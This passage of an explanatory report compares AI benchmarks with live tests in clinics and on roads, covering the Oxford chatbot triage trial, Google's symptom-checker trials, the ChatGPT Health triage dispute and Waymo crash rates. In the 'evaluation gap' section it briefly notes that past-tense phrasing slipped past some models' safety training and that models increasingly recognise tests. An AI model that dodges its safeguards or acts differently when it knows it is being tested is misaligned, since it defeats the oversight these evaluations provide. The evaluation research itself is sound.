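# Testing AI in live use: what clinics and roads reveal that benchmarks miss

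## How a live test differs from a benchmark

AI developers mostly measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers and no real users or consequences. In a live test, real people use the system, or it operates in the setting its makers intended, such as a clinic or a public road. The two can give opposite impressions of the same system. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may name the right condition when a researcher gives it the full case, while a person who takes the same case to the same model comes away without the answer. In an Oxford trial with nearly 1,300 people, participants failed to get the answer about two times in three, according to AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

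Much of the evidence on this difference comes from medicine and driverless taxis. Researchers in medicine have long tested treatments in trials, and US regulators require companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles.

### Kinds of test

Several kinds of test fall between a benchmark and everyday use. The table is ordered roughly from least to most realistic. A vignette is a written case, such as an invented patient's symptoms, that stands in for a real one.

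| Kind of test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The system answers set tasks and a key or a grader scores the answers | Whether the system can solve a problem when it has the facts | Users, and anything that follows from the answer |
| Simulated user | A second AI model plays the patient or other user in a conversation | Whether the system asks for missing facts | Whether real people talk and decide as the simulation does |
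| Vignette experiment | Real people work through written cases with the system | What people type, how they read the reply, what they choose | Real symptoms, and the results of the choice |
| Silent mode | The system runs on live data while nobody acts on its output | Whether accuracy holds up on the data of a particular place | What people would do with the output |
| Supervised use | Patients or passengers meet the system while a clinician or safety driver stands ready to step in | Early failures in real conditions, on a small scale | Rare harms, and how the system would do alone |
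| Randomized trial in routine work | Chance decides who has the AI and who does not | Whether the AI caused a difference in results | Very rare harms, other places, later versions |
| Monitoring after release | Operators or regulators count errors and accidents in ordinary use | Rare events and slow changes | What would have happened without the AI |

Developers like simulated users because they are fast and cheap. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, recommend them but concede that a simulator may share the biases and blind spots of the system under test. They argue that simulation alone should not be enough to certify a product, and that researchers should first calibrate the simulator against data from real use.

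In silent mode, also called shadow mode, an AI system runs on real data but nobody uses its output. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an AI system read X-rays in Britain's National Health Service while radiologists and other clinicians saw none of its output. This protected patients and ruled out automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, but it also meant the evaluation could not measure that bias. Practice varies a good deal. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical accuracy scores, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians had established about the patient. No formal guidelines exist for such trials, and review co-author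 Melissa McCradden would like hospitals to be required to run them before adopting a tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

The engineering body SAE International defines standard levels of automation that distinguish supervised from unsupervised driving. A Level 2 car needs an alert driver at all times, while a Level 3 car can drive itself in specified conditions with a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no human supervision under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which would drive anywhere, do not yet exist. Results from one level of supervision do not transfer to another. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 system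 tires the driver's attention, a risk that driverless cars do not have. Researchers therefore count driverless miles, with no human driver in the vehicle, separately from supervised miles.

A randomized trial is the only test in the table that creates a fair comparison group by design. Assignment is random, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. But a doctor who learns something from the AI may complicate the comparison by applying it to patients in the comparison group. Cluster-randomized trials avoid this problem by assigning whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician.

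Medical researchers treat these tests as a sequence. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, liken the first small live studies to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which check safety and performance before a large phase 3 trial of whether the treatment works. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, lays out six steps:

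1. development on past records
2. validation on records from other places and periods
3. a silent trial
4. a small study of clinicians using the tool
5. a randomized trial
6. surveillance after release

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025, and found that only three had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness, HealthDay (2026) reported. Only 2.5% had links to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after it enters use, found limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

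### Reading the results

Trials that compare two groups often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means the event is equally likely in both groups.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a vignette experiment that randomly assigned 34 medical students to use a language model and 34 to work without one. The students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others, so they were right 2.4 times as often. Their odds of being right were 77.5/22.5, or about 3.4, against 32.4/67.6, or about 0.48, for the others. The ratio of those odds is roughly 7.2, or 7.0 after statistical adjustment. That figure does not mean they were right seven times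 as often, because odds ratios look larger than ratios of percentages when the event is common.

The researchers gave a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 14.4 for the odds ratio of 7.0. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In practice, people read the interval as the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. An interval that includes 1 is consistent with the AI making no difference. This interval is well above 1, but it is wide because 68 students is a small sample.

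(The students' result also runs against the Oxford one, although both experiments put real people in front of written cases. Medical students may know better what to type and how to judge the reply. The cases differed too, so the comparison proves little, but it is a warning against speaking of "people with AI" as a single population.)

Road safety researchers use crash rates. IIHS counted 64 crashes over about 50 million miles driven by driverless Waymo cars, including only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. That is roughly 1.3 crashes per million miles. Judging whether this rate is good requires comparing it with the estimated crash rate of human drivers in the same places.

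Rates have confidence intervals too. As a rule of thumb, the interval around a count of independent events is the count plus or minus twice its square root. For 64 crashes, that is 48 to 80, or about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. For 4 crashes, it is 0 to 8, which is too wide to be useful, though the rule is crude for counts this small. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so a fleet has to drive far more miles before its death rate is precise enough to be useful.

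### Where the gap opens

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report describes three weaknesses in current testing.

Many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, and some models have been trained on the questions. Benchmark scores may also fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers cannot anticipate every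 input. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around some models' safety training. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which weakens any test they can recognize.

Bengio and colleagues' evidence predates December 2025, so their examples come from older models. They take the finding about warm models to imply that some harms surface only in deployment. It could equally mean that the benchmarks failed to test for the right things and that better ones would have caught the errors.

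Live performance can diverge from the benchmark in at least four places between the system and the result, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A benchmark question supplies the facts its writer decided were relevant, but in live use an AI system may not receive the information it needs. A patient who does not know which symptoms matter may leave out the one that would settle the diagnosis, and a parked truck can hide a pedestrian from a self-driving car's sensors.

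A live test includes what users do with a model's output. They may misread good advice, ignore it, or follow bad advice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well a person and the model did together. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret replies and adapt a tool for their own purposes, and they object that most evaluations treat it as noise to remove. Users' own reports are a poor substitute for measurement. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks with AI, though they believed it was making them more productive. A driverless taxi has no user of this kind because the car acts on its own output, but other drivers and pedestrians still have to respond to what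 it does.

The setting of a live test can differ from the one that produced the test data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, which is the chance that it ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one. In silent mode, on 523 kidneys from new clinic visits, its score fell to 0.50, no better than random guessing, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

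The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and that the affected side differed. Giving the model that information raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85, and the retrained model scored about 0.91 on a further set of patients. No clinician saw a wrong prediction in the meantime. Neither a benchmark built from the original files nor a vignette experiment would have shown the fault.

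A better decision may not change the result. A correct diagnosis, for example, may come too late to matter, or lead to the treatment the patient would have had anyway. A process outcome measures how well people did the work, such as whether the recorded diagnosis was appropriate. A patient outcome measures what happened to the patient, such as recovery or death. *AI as an intervention* argues for judging medical AI by patient outcomes from the start of development, though it acknowledges that this requires expensive randomized trials. In driving, the result follows much sooner, since a bad decision by the car can cause a crash a second later.

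A randomized trial that measures patient outcomes captures all four at once, but a disappointing result does not by itself show which one was responsible.

Mondal and Bhardwaj sort the failures differently, by what is wrong with the measurement. They collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law and found three patterns:

- *Proxy displacement* is the use of a convenient score in place of the thing that matters. Code generators do well on tests of whether their programs run correctly, yet nearly 40% of the solutions in one study had security vulnerabilities. A health program that used cost as a stand-in for medical need enrolled too few Black patients.
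- *Temporal collapse* is mistaking performance in the moment for lasting ability. Students finish more exercises with a chatbot and may remember no more afterwards.
- *Distributional concealment* is a good average that hides bad results for some groups or places, as when a medical system works at one hospital and fails at another.

The four places above don't cover temporal collapse, in which harm builds up in the user over months. Even a randomized trial will miss it if the trial ends too soon. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose their 28 cases to illustrate failure, so the collection cannot show how often a good benchmark score carries over to real use. Several of the cases, including a criminal risk score and a hospital's sepsis alarm, involve older predictive software rather than the generative AI in the paper's title.

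### Three views of what to do

Researchers who agree that the gap exists disagree about how to close it. Some think developers should test systems with diverse, real users before release, much as drug makers run clinical trials. Adam Mahdi, the Oxford trial's senior author, calls for this in University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Others blame poor benchmarks and think that harder, cleaner and more lifelike ones, together with good simulations, can close most of the gap. A third group thinks developers should release systems gradually, under supervision, and measure what happens in use.

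## The case for testing with real users before release

Mahdi, who ran the Oxford trial with its lead author, Andrew Bean, said in the University of Oxford announcement that standardized tests alone could not show whether AI systems were safe for the public. Mahdi compared testing with real users to drug trials, which a new medicine has to go through however promising it looks in the laboratory.

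In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues propose to developers, policymakers and regulators that models be tested with real users before release. The testing would start with written cases, which put no patient at risk, and move to more realistic conditions once models do well on those.

Testing with real users before release is worth the trouble only if people do much worse with a model than the model does alone, and cheaper tests fail to reveal that gap. The Oxford team tested both conditions.

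The question is practical because people already use AI for health concerns. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should go), cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five involved assessing personal symptoms or discussing a condition.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten vignettes of things that happen to people at home, from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each one until all three agreed which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the researchers pooled these lists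 into an answer key. Every vignette also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The team recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the national population. It randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta, or Command R+ from Cohere, or to a control group with no assigned chatbot. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two vignettes, and the team kept recruiting until it had 600 responses from each of the four groups.

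Participants answered two questions: which service they needed, and which medical conditions had influenced that choice. The first answer counted as right only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. Scoring for the second was more generous, since one match with the key was enough, wrong guesses cost nothing and the matching program forgave misspellings. (Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so few of them gained much from this.)

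For comparison, the researchers gave each model the full vignettes and the same questions directly, 60 times per vignette. They also searched every conversation for conditions the chatbot had mentioned.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full vignette | Mentions one in conversation with a participant | Chooses the right level of care when given the full vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
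| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants using those models named one in fewer than 34.5%. In some cases, the model never mentioned a relevant condition because the conversation contained less information than the vignette. In others, the model mentioned one, but the participant didn't include it in their final answer.

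The second loss was at least as large as the first. With GPT-4o, scores fell 29 percentage points between the vignette and the conversation, and at least 31 more between the conversation and the users' answers. For Command R+, the two losses were about 18 points and at least 38. A chatbot that asked better questions might eliminate the first loss without reducing the second.

The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of its suggestions were in the answer key. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were in the key. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have scored about 34%, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad.

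The controls, who searched the web, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The chatbot users succeeded less than 34.5% of the time, so the controls succeeded no more than about 48% of the time.

### Choosing where to go

The 95% and 34% figures are for naming a condition, but the choice of care probably matters more to a patient. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants with a chatbot did so in fewer than 44.2%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. No chatbot group differed significantly from the controls, and all the groups, including the controls, tended to judge cases less urgent than they were (under-triage).

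The gap between model and user was roughly 12 points for levels of care instead of 60, mostly because the models were not very good at the task themselves. Llama 3 on its own did not do significantly better than its users. Researchers could have found that weakness with an ordinary benchmark on levels of care, without recruiting anybody. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, suggests the models are weak here because they are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, and much less on the free-form decision-making that doctors learn on the job (The Star, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026, reprinted from the *New York Times*).

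The result "no better than the control group" also needs careful interpretation. With 600 responses per group and success rates near 43%, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is more than 5 percentage points either way. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit from these chatbots but could easily have missed a small one.

### What went wrong in the conversations

To find causes, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one chosen at random for each pairing of model and vignette. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In one case, the model suggested indigestion after the participant reported severe stomach pains after eating but left out where the pain was and how often it came, details that point to gallstones.

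The models also made mistakes. Twice a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Twice a model focused on a single irrelevant term, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One conversation included part of a US phone number and advice to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line, though all the participants were in Britain.

Participants also used the chatbots in ways that exam questions don't reproduce. Several asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which narrowed the model's likely answers. Two seem to have trusted the model as they would a person, one because it "seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld a symptom and later used it to check the model's suggestions. Some noticed a mistake and steered the conversation back to a correct answer.

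The thirty transcripts are good evidence that each kind of failure happens, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often. If 16 of the 30 began with partial information, the true share across all the conversations could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

In the best-known pair of transcripts, which concerns the subarachnoid hemorrhage case, two participants told GPT-4o about a very bad headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o advised one to rest in a dark room and take painkillers, and told the other to go to the emergency department. Bean commented in The Star that "very, very small words make very big differences".

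The wording differed only slightly, but the second participant included an important detail that the first left out, which was that the headache had come on suddenly. The pair is therefore a weaker example of a model giving opposite answers to the same question than most news coverage implied, and a better example of a patient not knowing which detail mattered. That hardly excuses GPT-4o's answer to the first participant. The first message already mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, both of which GPT-4o treated as warning signs in the other conversation, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

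*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main lesson of the Oxford trial is that the models knew enough to ask for missing details, but no training objective rewarded them for asking. It cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which researchers cut the patient's history from complete to 20% complete. The share of cases in which models recognized that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. This argument explains well why models failed to ask for missing details, but it is less useful for explaining why some participants received the right suggestion and did not use it.

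### Would cheaper tests have given warning?

Bean and colleagues ran two cheaper tests on the same models and compared the results with those of their participants.

For the first, they selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions from the study's vignettes in MedQA, a widely used benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. Their scores were higher than the participants' success rate at naming conditions in all 30 pairings of model and vignette, and at choosing care in 26. The researchers were more worried that the scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants fared. In several pairings, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the right answer.

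The lack of correlation is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because some conditions had few questions. Pneumonia had 40, but subarachnoid hemorrhage had 10 and tinnitus had 6. With six questions, each answer changes the score by about 17 points, and that much noise would hide a modest relationship if there were one.

In the second test, simulated users replaced the participants. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a vignette and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated users did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right care 57.3% of the time. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 pairings of vignette and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right care or none did.

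The team checked whether simulated and real users scored low on the same vignettes. For each model, they fitted a line through the two sets of scores. A slope of 1 would mean that on vignettes where simulated users scored 10 points higher, real users also scored 10 points higher, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for choice of care, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

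This is strong evidence that these simulated users could not stand in for real people, but they might still have given some warning. The models' success at naming conditions fell from 95% with the full vignette to 61% with simulated users, which would have given a developer good reason to look further before release. The simulation understated the problem and misidentified where it occurred. The evidence is also limited, because each slope comes from only ten vignettes and all the simulated patients came from one 2024 model with one set of instructions, including a warning not to invent symptoms. A simulator built to forget things and misjudge what matters might behave more like real users.

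Participants' own opinions would have been a worse guide than either test. After the trial, people in the GPT-4o group were more likely than the controls to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although the controls had been better at naming the condition.

### How far the result carries

The participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, told the *New York Times* that people may ask about invented scenarios differently from how they ask about their own health. Bean and colleagues accept that their design left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms, and say they chose it to limit risk to participants.

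It is unclear which way the use of written vignettes biases the result. A real patient can answer a follow-up question by noticing where it hurts, while a participant can only reread the page. However, the page had already described the symptoms clearly, including the decisive ones, and real patients have to find those words themselves. Paid volunteers may also put in less effort than someone who is worried. But the controls had the same pay and vignettes, so low effort does not readily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the controls.

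The objection that the models are outdated is more serious. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company had phased out the version in the trial and that current models were significantly better at health questions. By the company's figures, current models are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Such questions could draw out the missing information, but they were rare enough before that they may still be rare after a sixfold increase.

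Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance and expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks. But they doubt that the gains will reach users, because the models they tested already named conditions correctly about 95% of the time and the people using them did not benefit. This argument holds for naming a condition, where the models had almost no room to improve. But the models chose the right level of care 56% of the time, and a model that was right 90% of the time might well help its users choose better too.

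Doctors who have read the same evidence give patients opposite advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considered the trial and a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. Other researchers dispute that test's method. He concluded that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now, and that the "litmus test" would be how well the chatbots perform in real-world triage. Robert Wachter, who is also a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use such tools, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

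### Later trials with the public

Google researchers have since run a much larger trial, with people who had real symptoms. For *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini language model. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed a conversation, each with one of five randomly assigned versions of the chatbot.

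One version approximated an ordinary chatbot. It was Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructed to keep to health topics and list possible diagnoses, and it let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user first. Two of these asked what doctors learn to ask when taking a history, such as where the symptom is, when it began and what makes it worse. The remaining two chose their own questions.

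The researchers counted a list as accurate if one of its first five entries matched a diagnosis the user reported receiving from a clinician. The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions from medical training and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

This supports Bean's view, reported in The Star, that chatbots should question people as doctors do instead of leaving them to write the perfect prompt. It also suggests that much of the first loss comes from design, which a developer can fix without a more knowledgeable model.

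The AI also beat doctors who saw the same transcripts, with an odds ratio of 2.56. But the doctors had to work from a conversation the AI had led and could not ask their own questions. Breda and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the effect is small because the AI stayed ahead on the transcripts that doctors rated most complete.

The accuracy figures exclude users who reported no clinician's diagnosis, a gap that matters more for safety. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported one, and doctors scored 517 of those cases. The researchers found that users who reported a diagnosis resembled the rest in age, sex and weight, and differed only slightly in their illnesses. But anyone who never saw a doctor because the chatbot wrongly reassured them could not have supplied a diagnosis to check. Some users already had their diagnosis when they started, and may have known what to mention.

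The trial also scored the AI's list rather than what users concluded from it, so it did not measure the second loss in the Oxford study. Because it had no group without AI, it cannot show whether anyone would have done better with a search engine.

A second Google trial focused more on the user. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used a version that gathered background information, explained what to expect and built a prioritized list of questions for the clinician. Others used a minimally prompted chatbot on the same underlying model. The structured version did better both in users' own reports and in ratings by clinicians who did not know which version they were judging.

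Clinicians' ratings of how good the conversations were did not correlate significantly with users' ratings of how helpful they were. Tan and colleagues conclude that each set of ratings captures something the other misses, which is an argument for including real users in the test but not relying on their opinion alone. They leave it to future studies to determine whether the preparation improved the appointment.

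Sivanathan and colleagues argue more generally that studies reporting encouraging results with real patients often screen out the difficult ones first. In one of their examples, AMIE, a Google system for medical interviews, took histories from 100 urgent care patients. Clinic staff had already established that none of them needed emergency care, and a physician watched every conversation, ready to stop it. In another, an autonomous primary care system agreed with the clinician's diagnosis in 96.3% of encounters where its confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the rest. Such precautions are sensible in an early trial, but they make the results limited evidence of how well an open chatbot would serve a frightened person with an unexplained headache at two in the morning.

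Answering the Oxford result would take a trial with a current model, a control group and a score for what people decide. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). The comparison will be harder to set up than in 2024, when search engines rarely put AI summaries above their results, so people who searched the web mostly read pages such as the NHS's. A control group that searches today may use AI without choosing to.

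### A broader version of the argument

Schwartz and Waters make a similar case for AI in general. Their paper sets out FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University. They write for people who decide whether an organization should adopt an AI system and have little evidence beyond benchmark scores and the occasional pilot.

Schwartz and Waters sort the evidence into three layers. Benchmarks give abstract knowledge of what a model can do in principle. Pilots, audits and incident reports give contextual knowledge of what happened in one place. Schwartz and Waters find that the third layer, systematic knowledge gathered across many organizations and over time, is missing. A manager could use it to judge whether a tool saves staff work or creates more.

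They use the medical analogy in almost the opposite way to Mahdi. They argue that today's AI evaluation already resembles a clinical trial, because it tests a product under tight controls, and that the field needs something closer to epidemiology. They point out that an executive cannot learn from a lab test how a language model will change the work of a particular office, just as a city planner cannot learn from a clinical trial how a virus will spread through a particular school system.

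The disagreement is partly about words, since Mahdi's complaint is that chatbots have not been through anything like a trial. But clinical trials do differ from epidemiology in having an end point, after which a product that passes goes on sale. Requiring a trial before release suits a drug, which stays the same molecule after approval. Developers change chatbots every few months, so the same requirement for chatbots would need a rule for when a revised model has to be tested again. It would also need to say which products it covers, because people take their symptoms to general-purpose assistants that nobody released as medical devices.

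FRAME's planned method falls between the two. In a "testing sandbox", thousands of people would work remotely through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and record how they used, adapted or gave up on them. Software would log whether they overrode the AI's recommendations or went back to their old way of working. Sponsors would share the infrastructure so that each organization wouldn't have to build its own. The method is still a design and has no results yet. It would also share some of Oxford's limits, since the tasks are invented and the riskiest ones would have to be replaced with harmless stand-ins.

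To test whether simulations could replace people, FRAME would run scripted chatbot sessions on the same tasks as the human panels and score both the same way. If the gap between their scores were consistent across systems, developers could run only the cheaper scripted sessions and correct for it. In the Oxford data, the gap varied too much between vignettes for such a correction to have worked.

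## The case for better benchmarks and simulations

Someone who favors offline testing can accept that the Oxford trial's simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones and conclude that researchers should build better simulated patients. The same reasoning applies to many gaps between benchmarks and live use. If a medical model does well on exam questions but badly with patients, the exam may have tested the wrong thing. A question that supplies every relevant fact can't show whether a model would ask for them, but a test writer can fix that without recruiting participants.

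Developers can also easily rerun an offline test on every new release, whereas the models in the Oxford trial were out of date by the time its results appeared. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, for example, compares three recent chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 50 responses to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

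The argument is stronger for driving because live tests can kill people. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that road tests expose other road users to the failures the tests are meant to find. Showing that a system's fatality rate is comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometers, and a software change can require new evidence. In a simulator, engineers can test a child running out from behind a parked van as often as they like, at any speed and in any weather.

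### The ChatGPT Health dispute

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the tool had under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Three physicians assigned each vignette one of four levels of care: A for staying at home and watching the symptoms, B for an appointment in the coming weeks, C for an appointment within a day or two, and D for going straight to the emergency department. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring levels. The team ran each vignette 16 times, producing 960 responses, and varied the patient's race and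 sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had difficulty getting care.

On the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0% of responses to level B cases, but in only 48.4% of responses to emergencies and 35.2% of responses to cases that called for monitoring at home.

The emergency figure comes from only four vignettes covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it under-triaged the patient in none of 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate from 51.6% to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the product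 fails in use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, and the sixteen variants of one asthma case describe nearly the same patient.

The repeated variants were more useful for finding inconsistencies. One vignette described a patient with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal test results. That fault would be hard to isolate in a live trial, because researchers can't send the same patient through twice with one detail changed.

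OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. The researchers had prompted the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, rely only on the message, and choose even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, lenient, since real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

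### What the answer format changes

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

They first wrote 17 scenarios of their own and gave them to five models, both in the exam format and as ordinary patient messages with no restrictions on the reply. The models were 63.6% accurate in the exam format and 70.1% accurate with natural messages, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding.

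The asthma scenario showed the largest effect. The researchers changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times per model. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Judged by the letter answers alone, three of the five models would have seemed unable to recognize a dangerous asthma attack.

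An early version of the paper reported only this first study and presented natural conversation as a general fix for poor triage. The researchers withdrew that claim after testing six models on the original team's 60 vignettes in four formats.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level of care, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original restrictions | 81.8% | 17% |
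| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, natural messages with free-text answers did slightly worse than the original prompt, and requiring a letter helped. Much of the difference may come from how the researchers scored the free text. Two AI judges converted each answer to a letter based on its main recommendation. When a free-text answer to a patient-style message counted as under-triaging an emergency, the judges had always given it a C, the level just below emergency.

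In the ketoacidosis vignette without test results, for example, models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The judges mostly scored this advice as a C, but when the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs. A C seems harsh for advice that sends anyone without a meter to the emergency department, but less harsh if a frightened reader remembers only the instruction to be seen that day.

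The mixed result supports the claim that the answer format can substantially raise or lower a measured failure rate, which is narrower than what either side first claimed. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. In every format, the models did badly on the asthma vignette without test results, and even with the original prompt they chose emergency care in only 4 of 12 runs. The physician who audited the scoring did not think that patient clearly needed the emergency department, so the answer key may be wrong. The design also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring, because the models gave a new answer in each format.

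In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a third team (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test whether the models had misjudged the danger or had been too reluctant to send people to the hospital. They asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and separately for a recommendation.

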